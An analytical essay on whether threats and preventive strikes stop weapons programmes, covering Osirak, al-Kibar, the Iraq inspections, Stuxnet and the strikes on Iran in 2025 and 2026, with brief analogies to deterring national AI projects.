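Twenty years without nuclear use is only partly reassuring. Suppose the chance that North Korea uses a nuclear weapon is 3 per cent every year, independent of what happened in other years. It would then have a 54 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without using one (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), but a 78 per cent chance of using at least one over 50 years. The record rules out a leader who is eager to use the bomb, but it is too short to show whether a leader is very safe or moderately dangerous.

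Successful deterrence is also hard to recognise, because the only visible result is that nothing happens. The leader may have been afraid, or he may never have wanted to attack. After the 2003 invasion, *Saddam's strategy stirs debate*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, suggested that if Saddam had chemical or biological weapons, an obvious reason for not using them was that he had been deterred. But he had no such weapons, and HeraldNet's *FBI notes* quotes him later telling his American interrogator, "By God if I had such weapons I would have used them" against the United States. An observer who counted 2003 as a success for deterrence would have been wrong.

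Failures are open to dispute as well. In 2013 Syrian forces fired sarin at rebel-held areas outside Damascus, after President Barack Obama had warned Assad against using chemical weapons. American intelligence estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, as Defense Priorities recounts, and Obama then decided not to carry out his threat. Critics of deterrence can say that Assad ignored a warning, while its defenders can say that he correctly judged the warning to be a bluff. Similarly, anyone who thinks Washington never made a clear threat over Kuwait will not count the invasion as a failure of deterrence.

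Historians also have much better records for Iraq than for North Korea. They know a great deal about Saddam's private conversations because the United States captured tapes of them after invading Iraq. They have no comparable tapes from Pyongyang, so what North Korean leaders think of American threats is mostly guesswork.

### From using a weapon to building one

The record is encouraging on deterring states from using terrible weapons, but much less so on deterring them from building them. Threats against AI projects, including those in MAIM, are meant to stop governments from building something. North Korea built nuclear weapons, Iraq kept trying until war and inspections ended its programme, and Libya gave up its programme as part of a deal. Mearsheimer and Walt conceded that containment might not keep Saddam from getting a bomb, and that only conquering and permanently occupying Iraq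 could guarantee that he wouldn't. They argued for leaving him alone because other states could live with a nuclear-armed Iraq.

After the attacks of September 2001, American policy aimed to keep hostile states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Record (2004), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, described the war on terrorism as "really a counterproliferation war", meaning one that used force for this purpose. Evidence that Saddam would not have fired a nuclear missile at New York was relevant to whether that policy was necessary, but it could not show whether threats alone would have kept hostile states from acquiring the weapons.

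Stopping a government from building a weapon is harder than deterring it from using one. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a weapons programme advances in many small steps, and rivals must decide which step justifies carrying out a threat. Threats can also make the weapon more valuable. In the calculation for MAIM, threats that raise the chance of sabotage from zero to a half halve the expected benefit of building. But if the ruler concludes from those threats that he needs the weapon to survive, and its value to him doubles, the two effects cancel and he builds as before.

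Still, evidence from three countries is not enough to conclude that threats never stop development. A government that gave up the idea of building weapons early, for fear of attack, would not be counted among the weapons programmes. A threat to wreck a project may also be more believable than a threat to start a war over it, since the attacker risks less.

The good record on use is an even weaker guide to how a state with a strategic monopoly would behave. Saddam and the Kims had reason to be cautious because their enemies could destroy them, and they could never be sure those enemies would hold back. A state would lose that reason if superintelligence protected it from retaliation, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The record is more relevant to a state whose AI makes it stronger but leaves it open to nuclear attack. Such a state might use its new weapons as cover for smaller conflicts,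 as Saddam hoped to do with a bomb.

Threats also put pressure on the government that makes them. Sagan (2000), who examined the American warnings of 1991, called this a commitment trap. A government that hints at nuclear retaliation may feel bound to carry it out if the enemy is not deterred, because backing down would weaken its later threats. A government that publicly promised to disable a rival's AI project would be in a similar position if the rival kept building. It would have to attack, perhaps when it no longer thought an attack wise, or reveal that it had been bluffing.

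## Did strikes stop weapons programmes in Iraq and Syria?

Supporters of war with Iraq assumed in 2002 that America could disarm a hostile leader with tolerable losses. They had some evidence to judge this by, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iraqi nuclear sites several times since 1981. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. It is harder to say how often programmes were rebuilt after an attack, which is known as reconstitution.

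A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and engineers then separate it chemically from the used fuel. Enrichment plants raise the share of a rare form, uranium-235, from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. A reactor is large and hard to hide, but enrichment machines can fit in an ordinary-looking factory.

### Osirak, 1981

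Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor, later known as Osirak, that was much less suitable. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. The most sophisticated bomb designs need about 5 kilograms. Iraq could have had enough for a bomb in under eight months by Israel's estimate, but would have needed five years by the CIA's.

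Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium under outside observation. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit at least once a month. According to Reiter, diverting enough material for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as anyone noticed the diversion.

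Israel's leaders did not know all of this, or did not believe it. They remembered that Saddam Hussein had publicly called the French purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse in April 1979 and were probably behind the murders of three scientists who worked on the project, but it continued. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Prime Minister Menachem Begin put the case for bombing to his security cabinet in October 1980. His deputy and the chief of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed. Begin told them there would be no other Holocaust in this century, and nobody dared oppose him openly.

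On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin had wanted to attack before the reactor started up, so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material.

Saddam responded by freeing Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and putting him to work on a secret weapons programme. Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures are rough. Reiter does not say what years the sums cover, and he drew partly on accounts by former Iraqi scientists. Critics accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating his own role.

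The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the American invasion. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She found that Iraq's earlier work towards a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized". Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that the Iraqis meant to learn from Osirak in case they later acquired a better, uninspected reactor, and never meant to use Osirak itself to produce plutonium for weapons. Reiter thinks Iraq was already serious about a bomb before the raid, but he agrees that Saddam committed far more to it afterwards.

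The new programme was also much harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, because leaving would reveal his intentions. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was a ruin while Iraqi engineers enriched uranium elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing. As early as August 1981, US State Department officials accepted in a classified assessment that the raid had caused a temporary setback, but suggested it might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

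### Did the raid buy decisive time?

Many American officials thought strikes had stopped weapons programmes in Iraq and Syria. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields quotes Bill Clinton calling the raid, in retrospect, "a really good thing". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who argued in 2002 that Saddam could not be deterred, thought the delay had been shorter but still decisive. Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait, and the defeat, sanctions and inspections that followed kept it from getting one.

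Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful version of this argument. He wrote that by destroying the reactor, Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which caused years of supply and engineering problems. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Fields describes the work from 1981 to 1987 as fitful. By August 1990, nine years after the raid, Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000 of these machines, which spin uranium to separate its two forms.

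Even a short delay can be valuable, because something else may end the programme in the meantime. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a war, a coup or a deal makes a government give up its weapons programme. A two-year delay then creates a 19 per cent chance that this happens before the government can finish its bomb, and a ten-year delay creates a 65 per cent chance.

Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's weapons programme much. He argues that inspectors and French technicians would have caught Iraq making plutonium at Osirak, so destroying the reactor did little to set the programme back. Tamsett had said the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. Iraqi scientists also hadn't finished designing a bomb by 1991, a problem they would have faced whichever material they used.

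Reiter may be too confident about the inspectors. The IAEA visited Iraq throughout the 1980s without discovering the secret enrichment programme. But watching one reactor that foreign technicians help to run is much easier than finding an undeclared factory. Even if inspections had worked at Osirak, Saddam might still have started a secret programme. Reiter concedes this, though he thinks the raid probably made it happen sooner.

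On either view, Israel's success depended on Saddam's later mistakes. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, and for three more each year from 1997. Iraq never got that far because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed, which Begin could not have planned on.

### Bombs and inspectors after the Gulf War

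When the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. American aircraft heavily damaged some of the facilities they attacked, but many bombs missed, and other sites survived because the Americans did not know about them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts this campaign among more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941.

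The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let UN and IAEA inspectors look for them. Iraqi officials resisted. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the weapons programme. But unlike pilots, the inspectors could return with questions, check documents against buildings and watch equipment being destroyed. In 1992 they had the main centre for bomb design demolished, and by early 1994 they had removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium.

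After it invaded Kuwait, Iraq tried to make a bomb from safeguarded uranium, including fuel that France had supplied for the Osirak reactor. Israel had destroyed the reactor in 1981 without removing its fuel. Iraq's attempt failed, but it shows that a strike can destroy a facility and leave behind material for a weapon.

Ramberg credits the inspectors with eliminating the danger, which bombing had only reduced. They did find what the pilots had missed, but the comparison slightly understates the role of force, which helped get the inspectors into Iraq. Saddam let them in only after losing a war, while he was under threat of further attack and under sanctions that the Security Council would not lift until he had disarmed.

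The United States used force twice more in the 1990s when Iraq obstructed inspections. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, which had survived the Gulf War largely intact, and Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enrichment. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Only one target, a plant with machine tools that could be used for centrifuges, seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Saddam did not let them return for almost four years.

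### The invasion of 2003

With no inspectors in Iraq, American intelligence agencies had to rely on satellite pictures, defectors and guesswork. In October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes was important evidence, because most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets, and the State Department's analysts dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

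Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of experts, then spent more than a year searching the country. Its first head, David Kay, had led the inspectors whom the Iraqis trapped in the car park in 1991. He told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong" about Iraq's weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the group's main findings that September. Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, and the team found no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq's ability to build a bomb had declined since then as its scientists moved to other work. The Iraqis had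 also destroyed most of their hidden chemical weapons in 1991.

Inspections and sanctions had therefore already done what the invasion was supposed to do. Washington did not realise this, partly because Saddam had secretly destroyed weapons and kept poor records, so his officials could not prove what they had done. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

Duelfer gave supporters of the war one real argument when he concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that the sanctions were weakening. An American president who left Saddam in power would have had to keep inspectors in Iraq for many years, against opposition from Baghdad and from governments that wanted to trade with it. But this would have been a reason to strengthen the inspections that had just resumed. The preventive war did remove any chance that Saddam would build a bomb, but its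 planners had badly overestimated the danger, and about 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis died.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel had its strongest case for a preventive strike in 2007, when its intelligence service obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. They showed a nearly finished reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium for its bombs. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA. American officials were confident it was a reactor, but much less confident it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating the plutonium.

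Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor. According to Fuhrmann, Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed the target "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would have caused "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor alone, on the night of 5–6 September 2007.

Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the wreckage, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning what it had been, and denied having built a reactor. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018, so President Assad was under less pressure to avenge it. Few other governments complained. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace the reactor.

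Several things made this strike unusually effective. Syria had put the essential part of its project in one above-ground building, and Israel found it before the reactor started up. Syria also depended on North Korea for the design and much of the expertise. Ramberg considers this decisive, because a country without enough scientists and engineers of its own cannot easily rebuild. Since the reactor was secret, Assad could not protest loudly without admitting that he had broken Syria's treaty obligations.

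Syria's civil war may also have helped prevent a new attempt. It began in 2011, less than four years after the raid, and Iraq had needed longer than that to make much progress after Osirak. The Islamic State later captured the area around al-Kibar. The raid clearly stopped the reactor, but its lasting effect is harder to separate from that of the civil war.

### What two statistical studies found

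Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a larger number of cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They listed every case from 1941 to 2000 in which they could establish that a government had attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically what made such cases more likely.

They found that governments mainly target nuclear programmes that frighten them. A government was more likely to target a country if the two had a history of violent conflict or opposed foreign policies, and highly authoritarian governments were more likely targets than democratic ones. The estimated effect of past conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 200 attempts. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020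 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the list of cases is complete.

The finding about authoritarian governments concerns the attackers' fears, which may be mistaken. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) later wrote in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that worries about how such governments would behave with nuclear weapons "tend to be overblown". Leaders may therefore choose targets based on the same beliefs about character that the record of Iraq and North Korea only partly supports.

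More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. But in a later survey of cases, Fuhrmann thinks that fear of the military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. The discrepancy may be partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset includes attacks that governments considered and then rejected. A president who plans a strike but cancels it for fear of retaliation took the threat from the weapons programme seriously but was still deterred.

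In 2011 Fuhrmann and Kreps published a companion study of what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks during wars were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. Such early attacks are also the hardest to justify as self-defence, which creates a dilemma for any government that cares about the law.

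Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime raids in all those years, at Osirak and al-Kibar. Most of the encouraging evidence therefore comes from one country's attacks on two unfinished reactors.

### The attacks that governments decided against

The historical record may also make strikes look more effective than they are, because governments tend to attack where they expect to succeed. Suppose ten countries have weapons programmes. Two rely on a single known site, and an attack on either has an 80 per cent chance of ending the programme. The other eight have scattered or hidden sites, and an attack has only a 10 per cent chance. If governments attack only the first two, historians will find a success rate of about 80 per cent. If they attacked all ten, the rate would be about 24 per cent. Anyone who uses the historical figure to plan an attack on one of the other eight will greatly overestimate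 its chance of success.

This is a selection problem, and the cases fit it. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel bombed them. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, so the plant would have been a more important target than Osirak, but attacking it could have started a war between the two countries.

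The United States made a similar decision about North Korea in 1994. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants, and the government had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon knew where the reactor at Yongbyon was and prepared plans to destroy it. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warning that if the Americans "pull an Osirak", the North Koreans "will be coming south".

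The United States negotiated instead of bombing Yongbyon. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production there in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze lasted about eight years without a war, which compares well with what the Osirak raid achieved, though supporters of preventive action can point to the 2006 test as a result of not attacking. By the end of the freeze, North Korea had also begun enriching uranium in secret, which bombing Yongbyon in 1994 would not have prevented.

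Selection can also make attacks look less effective than they are. Governments attack the leaders they fear most, and those leaders may be unusually determined to rebuild. A less ambitious ruler than Saddam might have given up after Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer herself regarded Iraq's situation as unique, according to Carpenter and Grufman's summary of her study in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (2011).

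### When delay becomes lasting success

In her brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends largely on how advanced the target's weapons programme is. A country that has just begun may decide that starting again would cost too much, or may find that nobody will sell it new equipment. In a country part of the way to a bomb, an attack makes the project more expensive but gives leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. A country that can already make its own nuclear material has the knowledge to rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade undecided leaders to build a bomb. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, but there are too few cases to test it properly.

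Foreign suppliers help explain why the two Israeli raids turned out differently. France declined to rebuild Osirak, but Iraq had enough money and trained people to try another route, and it bought centrifuge technology from West German firms. Syria seems to have had no such alternative. An attacker therefore has to know both where the target's main building is and whether the target could reach the same goal by other means.

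The attacker also has to find out what survived. In Iraq, only inspectors with access to sites, documents and scientists could do this. Without them, Ramberg warns, an attacker should be ready to strike repeatedly, and the target learns from each attack how to hide its work better. Braut-Hegghammer argues that even repeated strikes are unlikely to provide a lasting solution unless someone also addresses the government's reasons for wanting the weapon.

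Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these lessons to Iran in 2012 and were sceptical that bombing its nuclear facilities would work. The facilities were widely dispersed, Iran might have had others that nobody had found, and it had enough scientists and engineers to rebuild fairly quickly.

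## What did sabotage and strikes achieve against Iran?

By 2012, Iran's enemies had damaged its nuclear equipment with malware and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that year that bombing would stop the nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in an agreement with the United States and five other powers, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

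Officials measure the effect of sabotage and strikes in time, but in different ways. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning that uranium into a working weapon would take more time. A delay is how much later Iran reaches a given point because of an attack, so estimating it requires guessing what Iran would have done without the attack. This is especially hard because Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

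### Stuxnet

At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, thousands of centrifuges were enriching uranium. In 2010 computer security firms discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program apparently written to break these machines. In the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Sanger (2012) reported that the United States and Israel had developed it in a secret operation begun under George W. Bush. President Obama expanded the operation and continued it even after a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz and spread around the world.

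The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet, so somebody probably carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Stuxnet switched off the alarms and, for 15 minutes, drove the motors from their normal 1,064 turns a second towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium tubes would fly apart. It then waited 27 days, tried to slow the motors almost to a stop for 50 minutes, waited again and repeated the cycle.

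Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10 per cent of these machines broke each year anyway, and at that rate ordinary failures would have taken about 14 months to destroy as many. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the replacements, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet was designed to attack. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

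But the plant's output rose. It made low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power stations but needs much more enrichment for a bomb. *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, from Albright's research group in Washington, the Institute for Science and International Security, gives monthly production before and during the breakage. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones 2011) and *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond 2011) give later rates. The table shows the weight of the uranium gas, and Jones's figure of 90 kilograms of uranium converts to about 133 kilograms of gas.

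| Period | Low-enriched uranium gas produced per month |
|---|---|
| Before 23 November 2009 | 86 kg |
| 23 November 2009 to 29 January 2010 | 117 kg |
| Early 2011 | About 133 kg |
| Year to October 2011 | About 150 kg |

Production could rise because Iran had installed more than twice as many centrifuges as it was using. When some broke, the operators could concentrate on keeping the productive ones running.

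Iran still lost some enriched uranium to the breakage. In January 2010, about 3,800 machines were producing 117 kilograms a month, or roughly 31 grams each. If the 1,000 broken machines would otherwise have produced at that rate, and they stood idle for a year, Iran lost about 370 kilograms, or a little over three months of the plant's output. That estimate may be too high, because many of the machines at Natanz were not enriching anything before the breakage.

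Enrichment also stopped for up to a week in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) suspected in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that Stuxnet was the cause. Albright and Walrond found that by late 2011 Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce each kilogram of enriched uranium. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, from the United States Institute of Peace, reported that production was well below what experts had expected by then, and treated the setbacks as an opening for diplomacy.

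In 2012 Obama administration officials estimated the setback at 18 months to two years, much longer than three months, and the security company Kaspersky had suggested five years or more. These figures may include the expansion Iran would otherwise have achieved, as well as the machines it lost. Dawn reported in 2011 that Albright's institute thought Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

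Two scholars who examined the evidence in 2013 were sceptical. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argued that the Stuxnet attack showed how complicated it is to turn software into a weapon. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes his conclusion that Stuxnet "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay wrote that the need for secrecy had limited the attack, because sudden and total destruction would have given it away. Once Stuxnet became public, security experts around the world gave Iran free advice on removing it.

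Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and suggested that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as saying that "there was no setback during that period". She thought the attack had taught the Iranians to protect their plants, while foreigners who believed the programme was crippled paid less attention to its progress. She also thought it came too early. A similar attack might have gained valuable time if Iran had begun making weapons-grade uranium, according to Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme*.

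Barzashka concedes that output might have grown faster without Stuxnet, and that lost growth would be a delay. Her figures therefore rule out a large loss of existing production but not a slower expansion. Her claim that Iran benefited overall is harder to support, because nobody knows how careless its engineers would have remained without the attack.

Supporters give Stuxnet some credit for the 2015 agreement. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, argues that it delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a settlement, though it did not push either side into talks. American officials had also hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, and Israel held off for another 15 years. But Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, by the Cato Institute's count, so the problem diplomats had to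 solve grew during those years.

Attackers also killed four Iranian scientists and engineers between January 2010 and January 2012, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel. There is no good public evidence of how much these killings delayed the programme. Thousands of people worked on it by then, and a running enrichment plant depends less on any one person than a new project would.

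### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

The agreement limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent and to a stock of 300 kilograms of uranium gas. Iran removed about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The agreement achieved this without sabotage, and the amount shipped was roughly 30 times the lost production that the calculation above attributes to Stuxnet.

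The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, so other governments would probably have had most of that year to react. But Iran kept its engineers and thousands of centrifuges, and the main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. The agreement also depended on both sides continuing to want it.

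President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, partly because of those expiry dates. He restored sanctions, hoping the pressure would produce a broader agreement. For about a year afterward, the IAEA continued to find that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019.

In November 2020 attackers shot dead Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led a nuclear weapons programme that American intelligence believed Iran had halted in 2003. Days later Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and restricted inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut off power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and within days it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The attacks did not prevent these steps, and they may have given Iran's leaders an occasion to do what they already had reason to do, since Iran was also pressing the new Biden administration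 to lift sanctions at the time.

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent was a large advance because most of the work comes early. Ignoring losses, 1 kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 29 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, 1.7 kilograms at 60 per cent, and 1.1 kilograms at the 90 per cent that weapons makers prefer. Iran had therefore removed nearly all the unwanted material by the time it reached 60 per cent.

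In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about 12 days. This breakout time was shorter than it had been before the agreement. Supporters of the US withdrawal blame Iran for breaking the limits, while critics blame Washington for giving up limits that were working. The order of events favours the critics, since enrichment stayed low until the agreement began to fail, but it does not show what Iran would have done when the limits expired.

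### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning and the visit never took place.

The attack was preventive by the definition used for Osirak. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme halted in 2003. Israel said it had evidence of secret work on weapon parts and could not safely wait. Its worry was more reasonable than Begin's about an unfinished reactor, because Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and would have needed only days or weeks to enrich it to weapons grade.

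Israel bombed nuclear sites and air defences and killed military commanders and, by its own count, at least 14 nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. A submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and reported more than 1,000 deaths of its own. Its response to the American raid was restrained. It gave warning before firing missiles at a US air base in Qatar, and nobody was hurt.

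The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be active, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Trump said at once that the programme had been "obliterated". Other officials estimated the delay as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
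|---|---|---|
| 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | A few months |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| 29 June | IAEA director general Rafael Grossi | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon | One to two years, probably closer to two |

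The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow, but only months to install a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden workshop. The low American estimate was also an early one, and the agency that produced it had little confidence in it. Trump and the Israeli government had an obvious interest in high estimates.

For building a bomb quickly, Iran's enriched uranium matters more than its enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began, enough for about 10 weapons after further enrichment. In March 2026 Grossi told reporters that a little over 200 kilograms had been in tunnels at Isfahan when inspectors last checked, and that it was probably still there. That is enough for four or five bombs by the same measure. Reuters' *IAEA* (2026) reported that the strikes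 had hit the entrance to the tunnels but apparently left the rest largely unharmed. American intelligence had judged that the raid buried most of the stock without destroying it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Το θρίλερ με το ιρανικό εμπλουτισμένο ουράνιο*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting.

A small plant would be enough to bring enriched uranium up to weapons grade. Jones calculated in 2011 that the 5,184 centrifuges then working at Natanz could turn 20 per cent enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in 12 days. About 500 centrifuges of the same type would need four months, or less if they started from 60 per cent. Iran has since built much better models.

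Supporters of the strikes reply that Iran also lost people and equipment it needed to build a bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed that the strikes destroyed a plant at Isfahan for converting uranium gas into metal, a step Iran could not skip. Israel had also killed weapons design specialists. These losses may well have delayed a weapon by more than the surviving uranium would suggest. But conversion equipment is easier to rebuild than an underground enrichment plant, and nobody outside Iran knows whether Iran kept spare equipment.

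### War again in 2026

The effect of the June strikes could be observed for only eight months before Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February 2026. Real.gr's *Ιράν* (2026) reported that American and Iranian officials held talks on 17 and 26 February and had scheduled technical discussions in Vienna for the week of 2 March. Iran's foreign minister later said that he had offered in February to dilute the enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief.

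Both governments argued that Iran was again getting too close to a bomb, although Trump had insisted since June that its programme was gone. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Critics take the new war, which began less than a year after the June strikes, as proof that those strikes failed. Supporters can answer that a delay is still useful if the attacker is willing to strike again. Ramberg had advised any government that bombed without inspectors to prepare to do so.

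The opening strikes killed Khamenei. Iran responded much more widely than it had in June 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, hit commercial data centres in the Gulf and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's surviving leaders had less reason for restraint once their enemies had shown they were willing to kill the country's leader.

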